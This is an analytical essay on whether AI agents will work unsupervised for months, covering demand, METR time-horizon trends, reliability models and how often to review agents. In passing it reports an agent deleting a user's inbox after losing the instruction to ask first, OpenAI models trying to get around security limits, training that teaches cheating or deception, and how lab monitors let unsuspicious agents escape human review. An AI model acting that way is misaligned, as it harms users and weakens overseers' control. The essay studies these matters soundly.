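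Edelman, replying to *Mechanism 1*, doubted that companies would ignore such risks. He compared using a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from its owner's) to shoddy accounting, which companies take serious and costly steps to avoid. Another commenter expected society to bear most of the harm, as it does with climate change, and thought each firm would do whatever made the visible failures stop. Christiano expected tampering to cost companies something, but thought they could often train away any problem common enough to affect profits without fixing its cause. He also expected firms to tell themselves that if they didn't do this, someone else would. Edelman seems right about errors that quickly lose the company its own money, such as paying a supplier twice, but his critics have the better case where the harm comes late or falls on other people.

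### Where checking in is hard

Being able to work unsupervised for a long time is valuable in itself when contact with the agent is slow, impossible or too expensive. But slow contact rarely means a gap of months. A radio signal takes up to about 22 minutes to reach Mars, and nearly a day to reach Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft. A Mars rover has to avoid rocks without help, but its operators can still check its progress every day.

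In a few places, contact is impossible for months. Some floats that measure the ocean around Antarctica spend the winter under sea ice, where they can't surface to transmit, so they store their readings until spring. They follow a simple programme and don't need a capable agent. A robot that had to decide where to explore based on what it had already found would need one, but the market for such robots is small.

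Ordinary customers are more likely to leave an agent alone because checking its work isn't worth their time. Suppose an agent saves a household £5 a month by switching its phone and energy contracts. If the owner values their time at £20 an hour, a 15-minute check every month uses up the whole saving, while one check a year leaves £55 of the £60. Millions of people might reasonably leave an agent like this alone for a year. But each switch is a short job that barely depends on the one before, so this agent is more like the invoice agent than the shipping agent.

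Secrecy can also make contact risky. An agent that gathers information inside a rival's computer network risks discovery every time it messages its owner. The owner would want it to go for weeks without contact, and it would have to keep changing its plans based on what it found. Such an agent is much closer to the shipping agent, but most of the buyers would be intelligence services and criminals.

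## The case that the ability will come without demand from companies

AI developers may end up with an agent that can work alone for months even if no ordinary company asks for one. Skills that agents learn on jobs lasting hours or days may also work on jobs lasting months, and developers would then gain the ability by building products that companies do want. Or someone other than an ordinary company may want the ability enough to pay for it, most obviously the AI laboratories themselves.

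People who hold this view can accept nearly all of the case for short review cycles. They deny only that the way companies use agents limits what agents can do.

### Skills that carry over

Suppose a developer trains an agent on software jobs that take two days. To finish them, the agent has to keep track of what the user asked for, notice when an approach has failed, and leave itself notes good enough to resume from. None of these skills is specific to two-day jobs. The agent might be able to do a month of work as a series of days like those it was trained on, using its notes to continue from one to the next.

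How well this works depends on how reliably the agent's notes carry over what it needs from one day to the next. Suppose each night's notes have a 1% chance of leaving out something that the rest of the project needs. On a two-day job, the agent relies on its notes only once, so it would rarely lose anything important. But about a quarter of month-long projects would lose something important, as would about 59% of three-month projects. This assumes that the agent never recovers what it lost, which is too pessimistic if it can search its old files.

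Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a spring 2026 interview that he expects agents to manage longer tasks even if developers stop scaling up reinforcement learning (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). He argued that as pre-training (the earlier stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) makes models more consistent, they get a better idea of what good half-finished work looks like. Pachocki has a product to promote, but he has also seen more long agent runs than most people.

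Measuring in clock time also exaggerates the leap from a week to a month. An agent that works without breaks, three and a half times as fast as a person, does about 590 hours of human work in a week, or three and a half working months. So week-long training runs could already include projects that would take a person that long, though they would leave out most of the waiting, changes in the outside world and delayed consequences.

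### How long training runs last

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers have shifted from ever-larger pre-training, which drove progress until 2023, to training the resulting models further with large amounts of reinforcement learning. A natural first guess is therefore that an agent will work well for about as long as each of its training attempts lasted.

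In an interview published by 80,000 Hours in June 2026, Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, predicted that developers won't train on year-long attempts, and that "maybe" they will train over "a week or a month at most". Wiblin, who interviewed him, was more definite in his summary, writing that developers run reinforcement learning "over a week at most". Shah stressed that he was speaking only for himself. Wiblin notes that they spoke in December 2025, so the prediction was already six months old when the interview came out.

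Shah agrees that developers could easily train AIs to deceive them by accident. But he expects an AI that gets its score after a week to learn to get as much reward as it can within that week, cheating if necessary. An AI that tried to take over the world would need a much longer-term goal, and he doesn't think this kind of training produces such goals by default. He concedes that deception learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones, and that nobody has an argument that rules this out.

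Shah's argument is about what an AI wants. Even if it is right, AIs could still become able to work for months, because their owners can supply the long-term goals. An agent with no plans of its own beyond this week could still spend months cutting shipping costs if its notes list that as its job.

His argument about goals also assumes that the score arrives when the attempt ends. If a company also trains the AI on problems it discovers later, like the faked user reports in Christiano's example, the reward for two days of coding can depend on what people find a month afterwards.

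Evolution is a common example of a process producing goals that reach further into the future than anything it selected for. Natural selection has never favored anyone for their effect on the world a trillion years from now, yet a few people care a great deal about what the world will be like then. Most people don't, so the example supports Shah's concession more than it weakens his prediction.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described models that may act for "hours, days, or even weeks". A reader on an online forum contrasted this with the "week at most" in the interview summary, and asked whether OpenAI might be training on attempts longer than a week and whether that would change Shah's prediction.

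OpenAI's phrase describes how long models act, not how long each training attempt lasts, so it leaves this question open. If OpenAI does train on attempts that last for weeks, somebody has already decided to pay for long training. If it doesn't, and its models still work well for weeks, then skills from shorter training are carrying over to longer tasks. Either case supports the view that the ability is coming. Neither should be much of a problem for Shah's position, since his own figure went up to a month.

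### What could stop skills from carrying over

An agent that works for months will run into errors that rarely come up in a week, but their rarity alone isn't much of an obstacle to training. An error that occurs once every 60 days on average will appear in about one in nine week-long training attempts, so an agent that makes thousands of attempts will get plenty of practice with it.

Delayed consequences are a worse problem. Suppose the shipping agent can sign with a haulier that is the cheapest for ten weeks and then doubles its prices. A week-long training attempt ends before the price rise, so the agent scores better for choosing that haulier. More training of this kind would make the agent worse at the three-month job.

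Longer attempts also give the developer less feedback for the same computing time. If 10,000 copies of an agent work for 30 days on one-hour jobs, the developer gets 7.2 million scores. If they work on month-long jobs, it gets 10,000, and each score has to cover thousands of decisions. Pachocki illustrates the difficulty with the example of a maths or coding problem that takes a year. Everyone knows what would count as success, but it is unclear what to do on the first day. He thinks models have to learn to judge partial progress, and he is optimistic that they will.

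Pachocki also thinks long tasks share this difficulty with tasks whose results are hard to grade, which are common in medicine, law and finance. If he's right, a law firm that wants better answers to vague questions is already helping to pay for the development of agents that can work for a month, even if it would never leave one alone that long.

Over several months, an agent will also meet situations that never came up in training, such as a haulier going bankrupt or the company replacing its booking system. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, describes a simulated bacterium that learned to steer towards food. When he swapped its left and right sensors, a version that had stopped learning steered away from the food, while a population that kept adapting learned the new arrangement. The bacterium's controller had only twenty parameters. A language model can often work out what has changed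 without further training, but it still has to detect the change by itself.

Simulation solves part of the problem. Hauliers who take a week to answer in real life can answer immediately in a simulation, so a simulated quarter might take an afternoon. A developer could then train an agent on delayed price rises without waiting for them. But the simulated hauliers will mostly misbehave in ways the developer thought of.

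OpenAI has some direct but mixed evidence on whether skills carry over from short runs to long ones. Its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so they hadn't fully acquired this skill from shorter ones. When OpenAI trained a model specifically to remember instructions, it stayed aligned through longer runs. Tests designed for shorter tasks had also missed some of the model's bad behaviour, including its attempts to get around security limits. An agent can apparently work for a long time before it can be trusted to do so, and a customer who wants to leave it alone needs it to be trustworthy as well as able to keep working.

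*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues more generally that skills don't transfer easily. AI laboratories pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers for the exact skills they want. The essay compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which experts programmed their thinking directly, and concludes that models still lack the core of general learning. The spending does suggest that skills don't carry over freely. But a laboratory might also buy examples because they are the quickest way to improve a product, and the argument made the essay's author only slightly more sceptical about timelines.

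If skills don't carry over from shorter tasks, developers will have to build training environments that cover months, which again raises the question of who would pay for them.

### The laboratories' own research

AI laboratories are unusual customers because they can train the agent they want to use. They don't need anyone else to ask for it.

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki distinguishes it from a "research intern" by how long it can work on its own and how precisely someone has to describe the task. An intern can test a specific idea, while a full researcher might be able to act on an instruction as vague as "Go solve alignment". The Decoder quotes him as expecting "a whole research lab in a data center". Such a system would be much closer to the shipping agent than anything most companies buy.

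However, Pachocki also wants people to stay in charge and set the goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced in September that the intern had arrived on schedule, describes the researcher as working "under human supervision". The intern still needs a lot of supervision. From January to July 2026, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, but very little of their output was high-level planning. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly interprets the 3.1 figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI delegates rather than how many researchers it could replace.

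Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports similar results from Anthropic, which published an index of its own research and development on 17 September 2026. The index runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Claude reached AL4, called "leads", on 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at this level Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found none of the measured work at AL5.

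Even AL5 wouldn't necessarily mean months of unsupervised work, because the scale measures how little people are involved in a piece of work, not how long they are absent. An AI that found a bug, fixed it, tested the fix and deployed it without human involvement would qualify, and that might take only a few hours.

Long research in a laboratory requires continuous work, with decisions fast enough not to hold up the computers, but it doesn't require people to be absent. Training a large model can take months, and an agent that monitors the process has to respond to faults overnight, but a researcher can read its log the next morning.

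As agents do more work, people are under pressure to check less of it. At 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, a researcher who did nothing but review would have about two and a half hours for each agent-workday. At 100 to one, the researcher would have under five minutes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

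Laboratories seem to be automating the checks on their agents. OpenAI built a monitor that follows a long run, pauses it if something looks wrong and alerts the user. Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that an automatic monitor examined every action before the agent could carry it out. It blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person.

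If each of those 50 cases involved a different agent, people would need eleven and a half years to check 30,000 agents. This figure understates the supervision, because researchers also look at the work they have assigned. Even so, month-long unsupervised work could begin in a laboratory that monitors everything, because an agent whose actions never looked suspicious might never come to a person's attention.

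Laboratories also have stronger reasons for caution than most customers. If an agent introduces a subtle fault into the next model's training, the fault could carry over into later models, because each model may help to train the one after it. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and it paused some reinforcement learning after an incident in July. AI systems also seem some way from being able to build their successors. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reported in October that the investor Ben Horowitz thought this depended on four conditions, none of which had been met.

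Among buyers outside ordinary business, the laboratories seem most likely to produce the ability, because they want very long tasks done and can pay for the training. They are much less certain to use it without human check-ins.

In other kinds of research, systems can easily run for long periods under human direction. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The A-Lab has been running for three years and works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but people still decide what it should test next.

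### Defence and remote equipment

Most military work doesn't require AI agents to run without human check-ins. Planning an army's supplies takes a long time, but officers already meet about it every day. Jamming can cut a drone off from its operator, though usually for much less than a month. Some weapons that are left alone for months, such as naval mines, don't need the ability to plan.

Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are a better example. They typically patrol for two or three months and avoid transmitting, because a signal could give away their position. Headquarters can send them orders but can't see what they are doing. A navy that wanted an uncrewed submarine to do a similar job would have a real need for an agent that could handle faults, avoid other ships and revise its route for months without human check-ins. But it might want only a few dozen such vessels, and it would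 have good reason to keep their decisions simple.

Cyber defence needs continuous work and quick reactions. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, describes a system that data scientist Avinash Vootkuri built to help a company defend its network. Its agents investigate security alerts, gather evidence and discard false alarms before deciding whether to involve a person. This saves analysts from reading thousands of warnings, but Vootkuri keeps the agents within tight limits because a mistake could block real customers or let an attacker in. The company can run such agents for years while analysts still review their work every day.

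Hard-to-reach equipment often stays in contact more than one might expect. About every two years, the Sun gets between Earth and Mars and interrupts commands to the rovers for about two weeks. New Horizons, the probe that flew past Pluto, spent much of its journey in hibernation but still sent a status signal every week. Engineers would value a probe that could do more on its own, particularly when replies take hours, but they have little reason to want one that doesn't report back. The floats under Antarctic ice are a rare exception.

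### Hobbyists

Some people already keep agents running day and night at home. Many use OpenClaw, which runs agents on a personal computer. Goldman quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, whose agent organises his files, drafts plans and books his travel while he sleeps. He wrote that when his computer went offline for six hours, he felt as if his best friend had disappeared.

These users want an agent that is always available, which means a long deployment lifetime, but they don't want to go months without checking on it. Diamandis looks at the results every morning. Another user, Bret Greenstein, had an agent arrange for a dry cleaner to collect his clothes. It agreed a time by email, watched the doorbell camera to confirm the collection and told him when it was done. Like the shipping agent, it spent much of its time waiting for other people, but the job was small.

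Leaving such an agent alone can go badly. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tested one for weeks on a practice inbox before giving it her real one. It then lost her original instruction and deleted the entire inbox, although she had told it to ask first. She had to run to her computer to stop it. Goldman also repeats an investor's story about a friend who left a party early to get back to his agents.

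Hobbyists are more likely than companies to let agents run for months without supervision, because some will do it out of curiosity and they have no auditors to object. But few of them could afford to train a model for it, so they will use whatever the laboratories have already built.

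## What the trend in task length implies for months of work

If skills from short jobs carry over to longer ones, models should be completing longer and longer tasks. METR has measured this increase in models from GPT-2 in 2019 onwards. At the rates METR has measured, the trend reaches tasks of a working month between early 2027 and early 2028. But that date is for a 50% success rate on well-defined software tasks, and few companies would leave an agent alone for a month if it were that likely to fail.

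### How METR gets from tasks to a trend

METR's shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. In an eight-hour one, the agent has to make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster. For each agent, METR fits the curve

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

to its successes and failures, where *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

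METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. On these tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

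The trend's slope is more trustworthy than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's score together. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the slope, and the check couldn't rule this out.

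The human completion times are least reliable for long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only five of them. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

### From 16 hours to 167

The Time Horizon 1.1 plot ends with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, which METR added in May 2026. METR estimated that the model has a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" (with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours) and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

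Three doublings take 16 hours to 128, and a little over a third of another reaches the 167 hours of a working month. In general, the number of doublings is

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4.

From 3 hours and 6 minutes, the 80% horizon needs log₂(167 / 3.1), or about 5.75 doublings. Counting from March 2026, when METR evaluated the model, gives these dates:

| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches a month | 80% horizon reaches a month |
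|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | August 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| 207 days | February 2028 | June 2029 |

The middle row is close to the rate since 2023. The paper that introduced the measure put the central date for a one-month horizon at mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to either mid-2030 or mid-2031 (the paper gives both). Even the slowest row reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success more than a year before METR's central estimate, because models have improved faster than the old trend. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about two hours in April 2025. At one doubling every 207 days, the best model would have reached about six hours by March 2026, but it reached 16. The paper did allow for faster progress, with a one-month horizon possible in 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued.

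At four months per doubling, uncertainty about Mythos Preview's true horizon shifts the projected date for month-long tasks by less than a year. If the horizon was 8.5 hours, a month is 4.3 doublings away and the date is August 2027. If it was 55 hours, a month is 1.6 doublings away and the date is September 2026. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend to tasks of a week, a month and a year, leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours because METR considers such measurements unreliable. Someone who distrusts the Mythos figure can start instead from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes. A month is then five doublings away, and the three dates become February 2027, July 2027 and September 2028.

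METR has since changed its tasks again. In November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The dates above still use Time Horizon 1.1 because horizons measured on different sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the earliest GPT-4's fell by 35%, although neither model had changed.

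### Will the pace hold?

The straight line on METR's plot is an observation with no theory behind it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR calculates a model's horizon without using its release date, so the method does not force the growth to be exponential.

They also found that multiplying the horizon by a given amount isn't always equally difficult. For AI models, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly harder than tasks that take two minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 may have come from models passing through this easier range, as GPT-4o's horizon was only about 5 minutes. If so, growth should have slowed afterwards, but it hasn't obviously done so. The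 best horizon roughly tripled in the four months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, although METR can't measure Mythos Preview's horizon well.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, expects a slowdown for a different reason. It attributes the fast growth to developers increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a low base. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of all computing costs, developers can't keep increasing that spending as quickly. The essay's best guess is that doubling times will return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. If they don't, it expects models in early 2028 to have horizons of around six months. One reader replied that growth in the 80% horizon seemed to have slowed already, returning to its old rate after o3.

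The pace could also increase. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation by METR, which found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on an index of many benchmarks since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. An index score doesn't convert into a horizon, but the finding makes it harder to assume that growth will return to the seven-month rate.

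### Benchmark hours and office hours

A stronger objection to the extrapolation is that real work doesn't resemble METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, compares METR's trend with records of research at OpenAI. It concludes that extrapolations from METR's plot greatly overestimate the length of real tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap is growing.

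In an autumn update to its measurements of research acceleration, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rates are still far below the roughly 80% and 70% that METR's curve for Mythos Preview would predict if it applied to this work.

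We can fit METR's curve to these figures too, if we treat the tasks as taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to two and a quarter hours in October, doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2029. This estimate is very rough, since each curve rests on only two points, but it suggests that horizons on real work are also growing quickly, though from a lower base.

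The two sets of figures may agree, because how long a task takes depends on who does it. METR times people who are new to a project. In a test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems, and the agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, two and a quarter hours of that person's time could equal 11 to 40 hours of a contractor's, a range that includes Mythos Preview's 16 hours.

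So what a manager would call a month of work may be much more than a month on METR's scale. If a company's own engineer needs 167 hours for a project, a contractor might need 835 to 3,000. The length of task an agent can complete would have to double another 2.3 to 4.2 times to reach that level, which would take 9 to 17 months at four months per doubling. That would move the 50% date in the middle row of the table from May 2027 to sometime in 2028.

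Outside software, the delay could be longer. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. In his note on the limits of the measure, Thomas Kwa reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent must operate a computer by looking at the screen. A hundredfold gap would take 6.6 doublings to close, or over two years at four months per doubling.

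### How reliable the work would be

Most companies would want much better than even odds before leaving an agent alone for a month. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work out what higher reliability would take. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means the work a person would do in a minute. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

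*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀),

where *T*₅₀ is its 50% horizon. The horizon acts as a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why being able to do a day's work doesn't mean being able to do two.

The failure rate would be constant if a long task were a chain of steps and the agent had to get every one right. Ord took the good fit with METR's data as a sign that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, much higher than a constant failure rate would give.

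To find the horizon for any other success rate *p*, one solves the equation for *t*:

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5).

The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69. To complete 167-hour tasks 99% of the time, an agent would therefore need a 50% horizon of about 11,500 hours, or nearly six working years. Reaching that from 16 hours would take another 9.5 doublings, which would last until the middle of 2028 if each took 89 days, or until the summer of 2031 if each took 207 days.

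For Mythos Preview, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of a little over five hours. METR's figure is 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is 0.19 of the 50% horizon rather than the predicted 0.32. Other models show a similar pattern. METR's 2025 paper found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Agents fail on fairly short tasks more often than they would if their failure rate were constant.

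Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original model. If *k* is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, and Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the difference is large:

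| | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Chance of completing a 167-hour task | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 17 |
| 50% horizon needed for 99% success at 167 hours | 11,500 hours | 194,000 hours |

Under the revised curve, the prospects are better for a customer who will accept a low success rate on very long tasks, and much worse for one who wants near-certainty. A horizon of 194,000 hours is nearly a century of work, but only about four doublings beyond 11,500 hours. If growth stayed exponential, at four months per doubling, reaching it would take only about 16 months longer. Ord also notes that people's *k* is about 0.37. On a task ten times as long as their 50% horizon, that would give them about a 20% chance of success, compared with 6% for an agent.

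The 99% figures deserve little weight. Ord says that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, and that it isn't possible to tell from the data which is right. He calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

Kwa is wary of the 80% horizons too. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, the point where it crosses 50% and its slope. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even though the model is no worse at anything. Some of the gap between 0.32 and 0.19 could come from this. Kwa thinks METR would need around 300 very different tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon, with well under 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

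Any of these curves can also mislead about how the risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. The agent would complete about 75% of one-hour tasks, 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of twenty-hour tasks. The risk per hour never changes within a task, but it would seem to have almost disappeared after ten hours because nearly all the remaining successes would be on the easier tasks.

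Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that however precisely METR measures its curve, a curve that seems to show a falling risk of failure is compatible with risk that stays constant or rises during each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these possibilities, because they show how much success depends on the task and how much on luck. In METR's original data, Zhao's results for five leading models count against a constant or falling risk, but only under assumptions that can't be tested with those data. For the newer tasks, the answer depends on how METR obtained the times humans take. Zhao also acknowledges that human time may be only a loose guide to how hard a task is for an AI.

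It matters to a company whether an agent fails by chance or because of the particular task. If every month-long project had a 50% chance of failure, only a better agent would help. If the agent always succeeded on half of them and always failed on the rest, the company could learn which kind it had and delegate only the first. GPT-5's mixed record on tasks near its horizon suggests that both chance and the task play a part. An agent may therefore complete some month-long projects reliably long before its 50% horizon reaches 11,500 hours, but the company would have to find out which ones.

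### What a one-month horizon would leave open

METR chose one month as its target partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long. An AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn how a company works, as a new employee does, and then take on jobs that depend on that knowledge. The guess is reasonable, but METR's tasks can't test it because they are self-contained and come with full instructions.

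The tasks also can't show whether an agent would manage without supervision, since, as Kwa points out, none of them includes any exchange with a manager. This omission matters more as tasks get longer, because a programmer can easily work on a problem for an hour without asking anyone anything, but hardly anyone works that way for a month.

The horizon counts only hours of labour, so it also ignores waiting. Suppose a person would need 80 hours of work to cut the company's shipping costs, spread over three months because they have to wait for hauliers. Eighty hours is only 2.3 doublings beyond Mythos Preview's horizon, so at four months per doubling, agents would reach it around the end of 2026. But METR's tasks don't include a haulier who takes a week to answer or a manager who changes the budget in the meantime, so a good score is weak evidence that the agent would cope.

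Software can score METR's original tasks, and developers train models on similar ones, so models may be unusually good at them. In its November update, METR tried tasks that need more judgement. One was to design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the models' tests useful. This task is closer to what an agent would face if it had to decide for itself what was worth doing next in the middle of a long project.

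METR may never be able to measure a one-month horizon directly. People spent 2,529 hours on timed attempts at the original tasks. Nguyen and Fithian give about four attempts per task as typical, and at that rate the same hours would cover fewer than four month-long (167-hour) tasks. METR will probably have to estimate human times for nearly all tasks of that length, so any one-month horizon it reports will depend heavily on those estimates.

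## How reliability and review costs set the time between check-ins

How long a company should leave an agent alone depends on what a review costs and how much damage the agent's mistakes do before someone notices them. A simple model that combines the two, using made-up figures, shows roughly how much agents would have to improve before a monthly review became the cheapest choice.

### The model

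Suppose a review costs *c*, errors arise at a rate of *λ* per hour, and each error costs *L* per hour until a reviewer finds and fixes it. The company reviews the agent every *τ* hours, and the reviews catch everything. An error can happen at any point between two reviews, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, a standard result that also appears in *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*. Each hour, the company therefore pays

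*c*/*τ* + *λLτ*/2.

The first term is the cost of reviews and the second is the cost of errors. Longer intervals reduce the first and increase the second. The derivative, −*c*/*τ*² + *λL*/2, is zero when

*τ* = √(2*c* / (*λL*)).

If a review costs $100, the agent makes one error every 100 hours (*λ* = 0.01) and an unnoticed error costs $50 an hour, the best interval between reviews is 20 hours. The company then pays $5 an hour for reviews and loses $5 an hour to errors. The two costs are always equal at the best interval, so the company should wait until its expected losses since the last review equal the cost of the next review.

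Because of the square root, better reliability lengthens the interval slowly. If errors become 100 times rarer, the best interval grows only tenfold, to 200 hours. For the best interval to reach a 30-day month (720 hours, or 36 times the original interval), errors would have to become 36² (about 1,300) times rarer, or one error in about 15 years of continuous work. At the original error rate, a company that skipped reviews for a month would save $3,500 on reviews and lose about $130,000 to errors.

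Faster agents need more frequent check-ins. If an agent works ten times as fast but makes as many mistakes per job as before, errors arrive ten times as often and each does ten times as much damage per hour, so the best interval falls from 20 hours to two. Agents that spend much of their time waiting can go longer between check-ins. If the shipping agent is active only 4% of the time, it makes 25 times fewer errors per calendar hour. Even if each error still costs $50 for every hour that passes, the best interval is 100 hours, and errors would have to become only about 52 times rarer to extend it to a month.

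### The same formula in computing

Young derived the same square root in 1974 for computer programs that might crash, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*. A program that saves its progress loses only the work done since the last save, but saving takes time. If a save takes *T*ₛ and failures are *T*_f apart on average, the best interval between saves is about √(2*T*ₛ*T*_f). On one IBM computer, a save took 15 seconds and failures came about every 15 hours, so Young recommended saving every 21 minutes.

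A crash wipes out the work done since the last save, while an agent's error does damage until the next review. Both periods average half the interval between saves or reviews, which is why the formulas match.

Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, made the calculation more precise. He found that the time needed to restart after a crash has no effect on how often to save. Similarly, if every error costs $1,000 to repair no matter when someone finds it, looking sooner doesn't reduce that cost, so the best interval stays the same. Daly also found that the simple formula broke down when failures were very frequent, such as every 15 minutes when each save took five minutes. A company considering monthly reviews would be in the opposite situation, with infrequent failures.

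*Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* fits agents more closely because it balances the cost of checking against the loss from an undetected failure.

Errors that are hidden at first, like the wrong tax heading, don't shorten the interval either. In the model, an error that can't be detected for 1,000 hours costs an extra $50,000, but the best interval is still 20 hours. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) similarly found that, for computers, Young's formula remains a good approximation however late errors appear, as long as they are rare. For very long detection delays, *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) found that the interval between saves should be at least as long as the delay.

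### Errors that grow or spread

The model assumes that an error costs the same amount every hour, but many errors get worse. If an agent records the wrong price for a haulier and relies on it for every later booking, the hourly loss grows with the number of bookings. Suppose an error that lasts *t* hours costs *Mt*². The average error then costs *Mτ*²/3, the company pays *c*/*τ* + *λMτ*²/3 per hour, and the best interval follows a cube root:

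*τ* = ∛(3*c* / (2*λM*)).

This table compares the two cases for an agent that starts with a best interval of 20 hours.

| How much rarer errors become | Damage grows steadily | Damage grows with the square of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 63 hours | 43 hours |
| 100 times | 200 hours | 93 hours |
| 1,300 times | 720 hours | 218 hours |
| 47,000 times | 6 months | 720 hours |

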